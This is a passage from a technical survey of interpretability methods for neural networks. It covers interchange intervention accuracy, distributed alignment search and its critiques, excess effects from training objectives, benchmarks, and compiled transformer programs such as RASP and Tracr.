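Measuring how far the altered state lies from natural ones did not reliably catch such cases when Liu and Chen (2026) tested it in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They planted extra pathways in four pretrained language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt, and switching them off showed which successful interventions depended on them. Each distance measure was scored by how often it placed a success through a planted pathway farther from natural states than a genuine success, so 0.5 is chance. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", two standard measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means that successes through planted pathways were, if anything, closer to natural states.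 Neither measure exceeded 0.62 on any task.

Liu and Chen also looked for such pathways in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on one task, for one kind of search that they had deliberately kept away from the model's genuine subspace. These figures could be too low, because the check can miss a pathway in which every neuron stays within its usual range but their combination is abnormal.

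### Inputs on which rival algorithms disagree

Suppose a model correctly computes a + b + c. It might compute a + b first and then add c, or compute b + c first and then add a. It outputs 9 on the base input (2, 3, 4) and 12 on the source input (6, 1, 5). A researcher has found a subspace and wants to know whether it carries a + b or b + c.

If the subspace carries a + b, the interchange replaces 2 + 3 = 5 with 6 + 1 = 7. The base's c is still 4, so the output should be 11. If it carries b + c, the interchange replaces 7 with 6, the base's a is still 2, and the output should be 8. This particular pair of inputs is unusually informative. Going from base to source changes a by +4, b by −2 and c by +1, and no two selections from these changes have the same total. Every selection of inputs therefore leads to its own answer:

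| What comes from the source | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 9 |
| a only | 13 |
| b only | 7 |
| c only | 10 |
| a and b | 11 |
| b and c | 8 |
| a and c | 14 |
| Everything | 12 |

The row for a and b covers two cases, because the output is 11 whether the subspace holds the sum or the two digits separately. Only a subspace that holds just the sum should contain the same vector for 6 + 1, 5 + 2 and 4 + 3.

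Geiger, Lu and colleagues introduced this test with the same three-number task. They required the network and the algorithm to agree on every pair of inputs, which trained networks rarely do. Researchers now usually report *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of interventions after which the two agree. For a set D of base and source pairs,

IIA = (1/|D|) · Σ over (base, source) in D of 1[model's output after the swap = algorithm's output after the swap],

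where the bracket counts 1 if the outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. In the example, an output of 11 counts as a success for the algorithm that forms a + b first and as a failure for its rival.

The score means little if the inputs do not separate the candidate algorithms. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with the base input (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 6). Swapping x + y gives 4 + 5 + 3, and swapping y + z gives 1 + 5 + 6, so both algorithms predict 12. Their full test includes other pairs that do separate the two, but a researcher who collected only pairs like this one could report a perfect IIA for either algorithm. A good pair makes the candidate's prediction different from the base answer, the source answer and the other candidates' predictions. Otherwise, a subspace with no effect passes when the prediction equals the base answer, and a subspace that carries the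 finished total passes when the prediction equals the source answer.

For sums of random digits from 0 to 9, such accidents are fairly rare. The two algorithms predict the same output on 6.7% of pairs, and a + b is the same in the base and the source on another 6.7%, with some overlap. An intervention that did nothing would therefore have an IIA of 6.7% for the first algorithm. Such accidents are much more common on tasks with only a few possible answers. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that is correct on all four of its possible inputs but fails 6 of 32 interchange interventions, for an IIA of 81.25%. Eight of those 32 replace a state with itself and cannot fail. An IIA of 80% can therefore be strong evidence on one task and weak evidence on another, and it needs to be compared with the IIA for rival algorithms and for subspaces that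 should not work.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, made this comparison in a trained transformer. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 without errors. At each layer, they used distributed alignment search to search for 256-dimensional subspaces. This method trains a subspace so that interchanging its contents between inputs produces the predicted outputs. Up to layer 4, they could locate each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only the total was left. In between, the best-fitting accounts were that the model had added the first two numbers and that it still held the third separately. This fits the order of the text, because when the model processes the second number, it has access to the first but not the third.

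The hypothesis that the model adds all three numbers at once had perfect IIA at every layer, including early ones where no addition seemed to have happened. This is due to the ambiguity in the table, since swapping a subspace that carries all three numbers produces the source answer whether or not the model has added them. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis the trivial model because it specifies no intermediate steps.

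None of the other hypotheses was fully accurate in the middle layers. Pîslar and colleagues ask what an IIA of, say, 70% would mean there. The algorithm might be mostly right, or it might be a misleading description of something else. They suggest that a layer may be at different stages of the computation for different inputs, and they let different algorithms apply to different inputs. This makes the description more accurate, but it also gives the researcher more freedom in fitting it.

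### Base-digit extraction

Darade and Thorat's transformers, whose probe scores appeared in the previous section, are a good case for these tests because a short formula solves their task. With positions numbered from 0 at the right, the digit at position D of a number N in base B is

y = ⌊N/Bᴰ⌋ mod B.

The brackets round down, and "mod B" gives the remainder after dividing by B. For N = 500, B = 7 and D = 2, we get 7² = 49 and 500/49 ≈ 10.2, which rounds down to 10. Dividing 10 by 7 leaves a remainder of 3. The formula is an explicit algorithm whose intermediates are Bᴰ and the quotient before and after rounding.

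Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers from scratch on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The models differed only in their random seed. They were tested on held-out numbers paired with held-out bases, wrote each answer as two decimal digits, and were right 99.83% of the time on average.

The probe results made the formula look like a good account of how the models did this. Bᴰ and the quotient had both beaten the raw-input control, and the probes recovered both best at the token for D, Bᴰ at layer 0 and the quotient at layer 2. They recovered the final answer best at the last layer, layer 9, at the position that produces the second output digit, with an R² of 0.94 against 0.33 from the raw inputs. Training closed 89% of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one. The power, the quotient and the answer therefore appeared in the order the formula requires.

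If the models followed the formula in this way, the output positions would have to fetch the quotient from the D token. Darade and Thorat first blocked attention from the output positions to that token, in some layers at a time, and left all other connections alone:

| Layers with the connection blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0–1 | 73.08% |
| 0–2 | 55.85% |
| 0–9 (all) | 32.06% |
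| 4–9 | 99.75% |
| 2–9 | 91.04% |
| 1–9 | 35.06% |

Attention in layer 1 reads the state that layer 0 produced, so the models depended most on a very early state of the D token. The quotient was most readable after layer 2, in a state that only layers 3 to 9 can read. Blocking attention to D in layers 2 to 9 lowered performance by less than nine points. The drop from 73% to 56% shows that the later states still contributed something. These ablations alone don't rule out that the models use the quotient, because the probes could already read it well from earlier states. The ablations also block access to D itself, which the models need under any algorithm.

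Darade and Thorat next replaced the information instead of deleting it. Besides a key, the D token supplies each attention head with a value, which is the vector the head copies. They ran the model on one input, the *prompt*, and replaced the keys and values that the output positions received from the D token with those from a run on another input, the *donor*.

When the donor differed only in D, replacing them in layer 1 alone produced the donor's answer in 67.63% of cases and left the prompt's answer unchanged in 25.11%. Results varied considerably between models, and in one model the prompt's answer was slightly more common than the donor's. Information about D evidently reaches the output through several layers.

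They then replaced the keys and values in all ten layers with those from donors that differed from the prompt only in N, only in B or only in D. Each donor's correct answer differed from the prompt's. For N = 500, B = 7 and D = 2, the table shows what the output should be if the connection carried D, Bᴰ or the rounded quotient and everything else still came from the prompt. The last column gives the measured result over the test prompts.

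| Donor | D | Bᴰ | ⌊N/Bᴰ⌋ | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 300 | 3 | 3 | 6 | Prompt's answer, 100% |
| B = 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Prompt's answer, 100% |
| D = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Donor's answer, 99.84% |

Only the column for D matches all three results. A donor with a different N never changed the answer, though it should have if the output positions had been using the quotient. A donor with a different B didn't change it either, though it should have if they had been using either Bᴰ or the quotient.

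The two null results provide most of the evidence here. In the test prompts, N and B come before D, so when the donor differs only in D, the states at all tokens before D are identical in the two runs. Once the D token's contribution also comes from the donor, the output positions receive essentially what they would have received in the donor's own run, so they should give the donor's answer under almost any algorithm. The 99.84% is about the same as the models' ordinary accuracy. Donors with a different N or B, however, could have changed the answer.

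The order of the prompt also strengthens the null results. Only the output positions follow the D token, so its state can affect the answer only through this connection. The probes showed that this state carried the quotient, but the rest of the model made no detectable use of it. Darade and Thorat suggest that the quotient is present because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a transformation that helps at the output may also produce related quantities at positions where they go unused.

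N, B and D could still come together somewhere else before they reach the output. To check, Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of attention connections that could do the task without the others. They worked backwards from the output and kept each connection that reduced validation accuracy when blocked. The resulting circuits kept about 28% of the possible connections between positions and still reached 93.40% accuracy on the test set. Of 18 connections, 17 were common to all three models. In these circuits, N, B and D travel to the output along mostly separate routes and combine only there. Repeating the search with different thresholds revealed no stable connection that combined all three earlier. However, this kind of search finds one sufficient circuit, and the full model's remaining six points of accuracy must depend on something outside it.

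The study does not show that the models avoid the formula. The output positions receive N, B and D, and could compute the power, the quotient and the remainder in that order. Darade and Thorat did not analyse that part of the computation in detail. Their evidence also comes from small models trained only on this one task, although a five-layer version behaved the same way. Language models trained on ordinary text may organise such work differently. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) provides some evidence of a comparable gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses. It found that many features read by a probe for truthful and deceptive answers did little to drive the model's behaviour.

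In their patching experiments, Darade and Thorat also exchanged complete keys and values on one connection rather than intervening on a subspace. They therefore did not have to choose directions, and they avoided mixing two states within one vector. This is an advantage for a null result, because the exchange left out no directions that could have carried the quotient. But the experiment cannot show which directions of the residual stream carry D, or whether changing a few of them would be enough to change the answer.

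## Learning the subspace from its effect on the output

Unlike Darade and Thorat, researchers who study a subspace have to choose its directions. With probes, class means or PCA, they choose them from recorded activations, before any intervention. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Pîslar and colleagues used on GPT-2 Small, instead trains the directions until an intervention on them produces the output it should. DAS can find variables that the other methods miss, but some of its success comes from the training, and the main disputes about DAS concern how much.

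### The training procedure

Take again a model that adds three digits a, b and c, and the hypothesis that it computes a + b first.

1. The researcher states the candidate algorithm and picks the variable to look for, here s = a + b, along with a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions k.
2. The researcher draws pairs of inputs and works out what the algorithm would answer on the base input if s came from the source. For the base (2, 3, 4) and the source (6, 1, 5), this *counterfactual label* is 7 + 4 = 11. The model plays no part in this step.
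3. The search starts from k random orthonormal directions, the columns of P.
4. It runs the model on the base input with the usual interchange, looks at the probability of the counterfactual label, and adjusts P by gradient descent to raise that probability. The model's own weights stay fixed.
5. After training, the researcher measures IIA on pairs that the search has not seen.

Step 4 usually minimises the cross-entropy loss

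L(P) = −(1/|D|) · Σ over (base, source) in D of log p(label | h_base + PPᵀ(h_source − h_base)),

where p is the model's output probability after the swap. IIA itself would be useless for this purpose. It counts matching answers, and a tiny rotation of P normally changes none of them, so there is no slope to follow.

To keep the columns orthonormal, a program can train a rotation of the whole space and use k of its directions. For k = 1, it can train an unrestricted vector and normalize it. A linear probe is also trained on labels, but its loss depends only on the activations, while the DAS loss depends on everything the model does after the swap.

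### Equality and price brackets

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS on small networks. In one task, hierarchical equality, the network receives two pairs of objects and outputs whether the pairs match, meaning that both contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones. The natural algorithm computes a true-or-false variable for whether the objects in each pair are equal, then compares the two variables. DAS found a perfect alignment with this algorithm, spread over many neurons, and the subspaces did not break down further into representations of the individual objects.

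The alignment was also perfect on a second task, deciding whether one word entails another, but here the subspace did separate into codes for the two words. As with a and b in the three-digit table, a perfect IIA for a relation doesn't show that the model has already computed the relation.

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. The prompt told the model to say yes only if an item cost between two given prices, and then gave an amount. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers proposed four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly, and searched for the algorithms' variables in seven layers and at a range of token positions. Their version of the method, Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions a variable needs. It replaces the fixed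 k with a soft mask over the rotated coordinates. During training, the mask's boundaries move and its values gradually approach zero or one.

| Candidate algorithm | What the interchange swaps | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Both boundaries | That, and whether it is below the upper price | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
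| Distance from the midpoint | The midpoint of the two prices | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket as one unit | The pair of prices | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The two boundary algorithms are compatible because the second includes the variable used in the first. The other two algorithms did only slightly better than chance. Each boundary variable took up a few hundred of the 4,096 dimensions (5% to 10%).

These results were persuasive because the subspaces transferred. A subspace trained on one price bracket worked just as well on another. The best IIA fell only from 0.86 to 0.83 when irrelevant text preceded the instruction or when the answers were "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". These scores are the best over layers and positions, from the best of three training runs, so they are somewhat inflated.

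As a control, Wu and colleagues ran DAS on a LLaMA network with random weights, which could not do the task at all and so had no algorithm to find. They obtained IIAs of up to 69%, compared with 66% for a dummy that always gives the most frequent answer. They even found a subspace that moved the probability to the words "dog" and "give". These alignments scored 0% in every transfer test and on a random network with a different seed, so the trained directions had evidently exploited chance properties of one set of weights.

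The IIA of 0.90 in the table is also odd because it is higher than the model's accuracy of 0.85. The model followed the algorithm more often after the swap than it answered correctly without one. Wu and colleagues suggest that the intervention sometimes puts the model in a better state. Later researchers took this kind of surplus more seriously.

### A silent unit in a toy network

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that a subspace patch can produce the predicted output through a pathway the model does not normally use. They illustrated this with a network that copies a number x. The network turns x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and applies the output weights (0, 2, 1), which gives 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x.

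The first hidden unit varies with x but does not affect the output, so it is called *disconnected*. The second would affect the output but is always zero, so it is called *dormant*. The third carries x to the output.

Suppose the base is x = 1 and the source is x = 5. The states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and the output 5, as expected. We can instead patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the disconnected unit with the dormant one and leaves out the third. The base has a component of 1/√2 along this direction and the source has 5/√2. The patch multiplies the direction by the difference, 4/√2, and adds the result, (2, 2, 0), to the base state. The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

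This patch also gives the right answer for any x. The disconnected unit supplies the information about the source, and the patch writes some of it into the dormant unit, which passes it on to the output. In a normal run, the dormant unit is inactive, so this does not happen. A search based only on outputs provides no basis for choosing between the two directions.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The task, indirect object identification (IOI), is to complete a sentence that mentions two people and then one of them again. For example, the model should complete "Mary and John went to the store, and John handed some milk to" with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Earlier work had found that some attention heads in layers 7 and 8 add information to the residual stream about which of the two name positions to avoid, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use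 this to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and had seemed to contribute little.

This MLP's second matrix turns 3,072 neuron values into 768 outputs, so it maps at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space to zero. These disconnected directions form its *null space*, and the directions at right angles to them form its *row space*. Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction on the neurons and another on the residual stream after the layer, both to make the model treat the names as if their order were reversed. They then split each direction into a null-space part and a row-space part. The residual stream has no null space shared by all later components, so there they used the directions that have no effect on the three main name-copying heads.

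For each patch, the table gives the percentage fall in the log-odds of the correct name over the wrong one and the share of answers that flipped. A fall of 100% means that the model on average favors neither name.

| What the patch replaced | MLP neurons: fall in log-odds | MLP neurons: flipped | Residual stream: fall in log-odds | Residual stream: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
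| DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Patching the learned direction in the MLP had a sizeable effect, although replacing all 3,072 neurons slightly helped the model give the right name. Removing the null-space part of the direction removed most of the effect. The patch also made the MLP send the later heads a strong signal about name order, which it barely sends in a normal run. The result held for subspaces with 100 dimensions. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

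They saw the same pattern with facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along a direction trained on one pair of prompts could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, while replacing the MLP's whole activation did almost nothing. This may explain the earlier finding that a small change to an MLP's weights can overwrite a fact even in layers that do not seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is close to a patch along a single direction, so it could also work through a dormant pathway.

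They did not reject the method in general, and considered subspaces of the residual stream less prone to the problem. Everything the model adds at the last position goes through this stream, so no earlier component can bypass the patch, whereas the stream itself bypasses an MLP. The residual-stream direction passed the row-space test, lay close to the direction that the name-copying heads respond to (cosine 0.78), and received its signal from the heads identified in earlier work.

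### The reply, and a calculation that depends on normalisation

Several of DAS's developers replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). One of their objections is that the row-space test rejects even the direction that Makelov et al. call faithful. In the toy network, this direction is the third unit, (0, 0, 1). The output weights (0, 2, 1) span the row space, and the projection of (0, 0, 1) onto it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues patch with this vector. The states differ by (4, 0, 4), and the dot product of this difference with the vector is 0.8. The patch therefore adds 0.8·(0, 0.4, 0.2) = (0, 0.32, 0.16), and the output is 1 + 0.64 + 0.16 = 1.8 instead of 5.

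But (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of only 0.45, and the projection formula requires a direction of length one. A shorter vector shrinks the patch twice, once in measuring the difference and once in writing it. With the unit vector (0, 2, 1)/√5, the difference along the direction is 4/√5. The patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8), and the output is 5. The disputed direction can be treated in the same way:

| Direction | Full patch | Row-space part, not normalised | Row-space part, normalised |
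|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1), "faithful" | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2, "illusory" | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Both directions therefore pass only with normalisation. Without it, the faithful one does worse than the other. According to a footnote in the reply, the original code does normalise, and this makes the supposed illusion even larger, but in the calculation normalising makes it smaller.

This gives little support to either side. The toy network has a single output, so its row space is one-dimensional, and every direction with a row-space part ends up as the same unit vector. The test therefore cannot distinguish between these directions, including the two that the example was meant to separate. GPT-2's MLP has a 768-dimensional row space, so the test can distinguish between directions in it. If the code normalises the vector, as the reply reports, the fall from 46.7% to 13.5% was not caused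 by shortening the vector.

Both sides accept that the toy network has no privileged description. A suitable rotation of the hidden state gives the disputed direction the role of the third unit. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network copies x in more than one way and that DAS has found one of them. Makelov and colleagues reply that in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix two separate components, the MLP's neurons and the residual stream.

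In their reply, Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers in a model that solves the task over 90% of the time, and they consider such a low IIA a failure to find anything. They also distrust the log-odds measure, because it falls by about 50% when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, an unnoticeable change. Makelov and colleagues had expected this objection. Several components in the IOI circuit contribute to the same signal, and three with an effect of this size would together reverse the answer. The log-odds before the intervention also averaged about 3.5, far from zero, so the 0.505 example does not describe their data.

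The criticism of the fact experiment is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction might not work on other pairs. The candidate algorithm in this experiment also has no intermediate variable, since it amounts to "give the source's answer".

The two groups agree on the location of the name-order signal in GPT-2 Small. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and obtained an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. But they would regard a well-supported dormant pathway as a discovery about the network, not an illusion. This disagreement is partly about terminology. A researcher who wants to know what the model *can* be made to do may count such a pathway as a finding, but it is a false positive for someone who wants to know which algorithm the model runs on ordinary inputs.

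### Leaving the natural range

In the toy network, natural states have the form (x, 0, x). The patched state (3, 2, 1) does not have this form, but neither does (1, 0, 5), which results from patching the third unit.

Both states are harmless in the sense of the previous section, since each differs from the natural state (5, 0, 5) only by a vector that the output weights map to zero. In GPT-2's MLP, by contrast, the patch changed the signal that later heads receive. Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious when it activates hidden pathways, and they warn that any divergence outside the null space of the next layers could be pernicious.

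Grant and colleagues partly address this by adding a term to the training objective that penalises the distance between altered and natural activity along the causal dimensions. The term reduced both kinds of divergence, but they tried it only in simple settings, and it does not single out the pernicious kind. They leave open how to tell the two kinds apart in general. The main obstacle is that nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason, which led Liu and Chen to plant pathways of their own.

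### How a part can exceed the whole

Comparing the learned subspace with the whole state avoids some of these difficulties. Copying the whole state at one layer and position involves no training, so its effect cannot come from a training objective. Yet in GPT-2's residual stream, copying one learned direction lowered the log-odds by 140.7%, while copying the whole state lowered them by only 123.6%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen and measures how often it does.

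Let Δ be the difference between the source state and the base state, and let w be the gradient of the output, which is the rate at which the output changes with each coordinate. If curvature is negligible, an interchange along a unit direction d changes the output by

(w·d)(d·Δ),

the sensitivity of the output to d times the amount by which the states differ along d. Over a complete set of orthonormal directions, these products add up to w·Δ, the effect of copying the whole state. One part can exceed the whole only if the remaining parts together push the output back.

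The toy network is linear, so the rule is exact there. For x going from 1 to 5, the whole state raises the output by 4. Five directions give:

| Direction | State after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1), the third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2, the disputed direction | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2, along which the input moves the state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (0, 2, 1)/√5, which the output reads | (1, 1.6, 1.8) | 5 |
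| (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), halfway between the previous two | (3.00, 2.53, 4.26) | 9.32 |

The last direction has an effect of 8.32, the largest that any single direction can have, and the rest of the state would contribute −4.32. It picks up part of the input's change and writes it partly into the second unit, to which the output is most sensitive. This direction isolates x no better than the third unit does.

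In general, if θ is the angle between the direction in which the input moves the state and the direction that the output reads, Tanyel and Ayvaz show that the largest effect of a single direction is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times that of the whole state. In the toy network, θ is about 72° and the factor is 2.08. When the two directions coincide, the factor is 1 and there is nothing to gain.

Where a method ends up between these limits depends on its objective. Cross-entropy falls as the counterfactual label becomes more probable, so until it levels off, minimizing it favours larger effects and moves the search towards the last row. With an objective that is optimal when the output is 5, the search would stop at one of the other rows. It might still stop at the disputed direction, which has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so changing the objective can remove the excess effect without identifying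 the right variable.

### Changing only the objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They started at the *readout*, the residual stream after the last layer at the last position. Everything that affects the answer passes through it, so copying the source's whole state there has exactly the same effect as replacing the base input with the source input. They call this effect T and measure it as the change in the log-odds of the source's answer over the base's.

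When trained with cross-entropy, a single DAS direction had an effect larger than T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. The median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T, depending on the model. Training from the same starting directions using a squared-error loss with T as the target brought the median distance from T to 3%. The models and data were the same, so most of the excess came from the loss.

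The angle θ, measured before any training, also predicted the largest effect, with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6% depending on the model. On tasks with only two possible answers, the median θ was 79.7°, for which the formula gives a factor of about 3.3. Gemma-2-9B fitted the theory less well because it compresses its final scores nonlinearly.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether the excess arises because the whole state carries a second feature that works against the first, and DAS leaves it out. In some of the grammatical tasks, for instance, the two sentences differ both in whether the subject is singular or plural and in which noun it is. With pairs that differ only in number, the excess was about the same, with medians from 1.20 to 2.14 times T, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 before. Testing on held-out names and prompts did not generally remove the excess either, because a push that helps on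 every input also helps on new ones.

Earlier in the residual stream, a single position usually carries only part of the information, so they had to measure the effect of copying the whole state separately at each location. They compared this effect with that of cross-entropy DAS at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region, in six models with up to a billion parameters. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of these locations. At 4,300 locations, it changed the output although copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, even when they also copied one other region of the same layer. Most of the DAS effects at these 4,300 locations were small, with a median of 0.04 times T.

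Much of the excess came from attention. An attention head at the last position gives each earlier position a weight that depends on the state there. If the head doesn't respond to the difference between the two inputs, copying the whole state leaves that weight unchanged. But a learned direction can mix this difference with something the head does respond to, and so increase the weight on a position that would otherwise get little. The mechanism is the same as in the toy network, with the attention score in place of the output. When the researchers held all later attention weights at their values from the unpatched run, 58% of the excess disappeared, while copying the whole state kept 90% of its effect.

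Training with a squared error toward T still overshot, by a median of 0.09 times T compared with 0.11 for cross-entropy, because most places do not produce all of T. When the squared error instead targeted the measured effect of the whole state at the same place, the learned subspace's effect was close to that target. The difference of class means also came close, without any training on the output.

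These results weaken the view that subspaces of the residual stream are comparatively safe. As Makelov and colleagues argued, nothing at the last position can bypass a patch to the stream, but an excess still appears at the readout. An excess does not by itself show that a direction is wrong. Patching their residual-stream direction in GPT-2 also has a larger effect than patching the whole state, but the evidence about which heads write to it and read from it still holds.

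### CausalGym, RAVEL and MIB

Benchmarks for interpretability methods often give higher scores for larger effects, so the excess can change how methods rank. CausalGym compares seven ways of choosing a direction on 29 grammatical tasks, and DAS ranks first. The paper also reports scores for copying the whole state as a baseline, and the median DAS score was two to three times as high as this baseline at every model size.

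Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code passes the token positions of the base and source inputs in the wrong order, which affects 19 of the tasks. After they corrected the order, probes and differences of class means nearly matched the baseline on those tasks, and DAS still scored above everything else. They then rebuilt the maps of layers and sentence regions to check whether DAS had found better places to intervene. At the places where DAS scored best, intervening on the whole state had about as much effect as it did at the places where it worked best, so almost all of DAS's lead was excess. CausalGym also reports selectivity, as Hewitt and Liang did for probes, and by that measure DAS was no better than the baseline on the median task at seven of nine model sizes.

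Some of the benchmark's results stay the same. CausalGym used DAS to trace how information about words like "no" travels through a sentence to license words like "any", and the route it described matches the places where copying the whole state has the largest effects.

RAVEL and MIB mostly score how often the altered output matches the counterfactual label. RAVEL tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's language, while leaving others alone, and MIB covers several tasks, including RAVEL's. Scoring by accuracy limits how much of an excess effect appears in the score, because pushing the output further does not raise the score once the answer is right, but it does not remove the excess. Tanyel and Ayvaz did not rerun the RAVEL and MIB rankings, but they computed accuracies for their own directions. At about half of the places in the models where DAS had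 a larger effect than the whole state, it was also significantly more accurate. At the other places, two methods with the same accuracy could differ widely in how far they pushed the output.

RAVEL also shows that the comparison with copying the whole state isn't useful when the other attributes must stay the same. Copying the whole state replaces them all, so it is bound to fail.

### A check for learned effects

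Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing the effect of any learned direction with the effect of copying the whole state at the same place, either alone or together with one other region if that gives a larger effect. The researcher should then report the ratio of the learned effect to this reference and attribute any surplus to the training objective. If copying the whole state has no positive effect, the learned effect does not count as evidence that the model uses that place. In every case, the researcher should also repeat the learned patch with attention held fixed.

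Their running example is Qwen2.5-0.5B completing a film review, "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". Effects are in multiples of T:

| Place | Whole state | DAS | DAS with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Readout | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

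DAS alone makes "cherished" at layer 10 look more important for the sentiment than "sweet" at layer 2. Patching the whole state reverses this order. With attention held fixed, the effect of patching the learned subspace at "cherished" falls to the level of patching the whole state. Holding attention fixed makes no difference at the readout, because no attention layers come after it.

The check measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction belongs to the right variable. The disputed direction in the toy network would pass it with a ratio of exactly 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz also worked only with base models, and inside the networks they worked with only one direction at a time.

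It applies less directly to tests of an algorithm. In all their tasks the counterfactual label is the source's own answer, so copying the whole state is a sensible standard. In the three-digit example, the algorithm predicts 11 and the source's answer is 12. Copying the whole state just before the output would give 12, even if copying a subspace gives 11. The comparison makes more sense at the token for b, where the model has not yet processed c. If the model adds a and b there and later layers use only the sum, copying the whole state at that token should produce 11 without any learned directions.

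## Models in which the algorithm was put there on purpose

The dispute over name order in GPT-2 was hard to settle because nobody knows for certain how GPT-2 solves the task. In a model whose algorithm is known, a researcher can check whether a method finds the right variables and whether it finds algorithms that aren't there. Researchers make such models by compiling a program into weights, or by training a network until its internal states match a program's.

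### From a program to weights

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language designed around what transformer layers can do. Every variable holds one value per token position. An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from values already there, as an MLP does. To move information between positions, a program uses *select*, which compares pairs of positions and marks the ones to read from, and *aggregate*, which averages the values at the marked positions. Together these correspond to an attention head. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

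Weiss and colleagues could work out how many layers and heads a program needs, but they did not produce the weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that does. Their running example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

1. `is_x = (tokens == "x")` marks each x with 1 and everything else with 0.
2. `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` lets each position read from itself and all earlier ones.
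3. `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages the marks over those positions.

Tracr reserves a separate orthogonal subspace for each variable throughout the network. A numerical variable gets one dimension, and a categorical variable gets one dimension for each value it can take. The compiled model has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input (the token, its position and a constant 1), and the last two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

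On the input "x a c x", preceded by a beginning-of-sequence marker, the first attention layer does nothing. The first MLP fills in `is_x`. The second attention layer then computes the averages. At the token "c", for example, it gives "x", "a" and "c" a weight of about 1/3 each and writes 1/3·1 + 1/3·0 + 1/3·0 = 1/3 into the last dimension. The final MLP does nothing.

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
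| `is_x`, after the first MLP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs`, after the second attention layer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In this example, both the right subspace and the effect of changing it are known. If an experimenter sets `is_x` to 1 at the token "a" just before the second attention layer, the outputs should become 1, 1, 2/3 and 3/4. A probe could still pick the wrong subspace, because the input dimension for the token "x" is 1 at exactly the same positions as `is_x`, and the variable can be read perfectly from either. But the attention layer copies only `is_x`, so changing the other dimension at that stage would not change the answer.

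Lindner and colleagues also used the model to test PCA. They trained a projection to compress the model's 14 dimensions into 8 while preserving the computation. The projection kept `is_x` and `frac_prevs` and dropped the dimensions for irrelevant tokens such as "a", but the first eight principal components did not separate the features the program needed from the rest.

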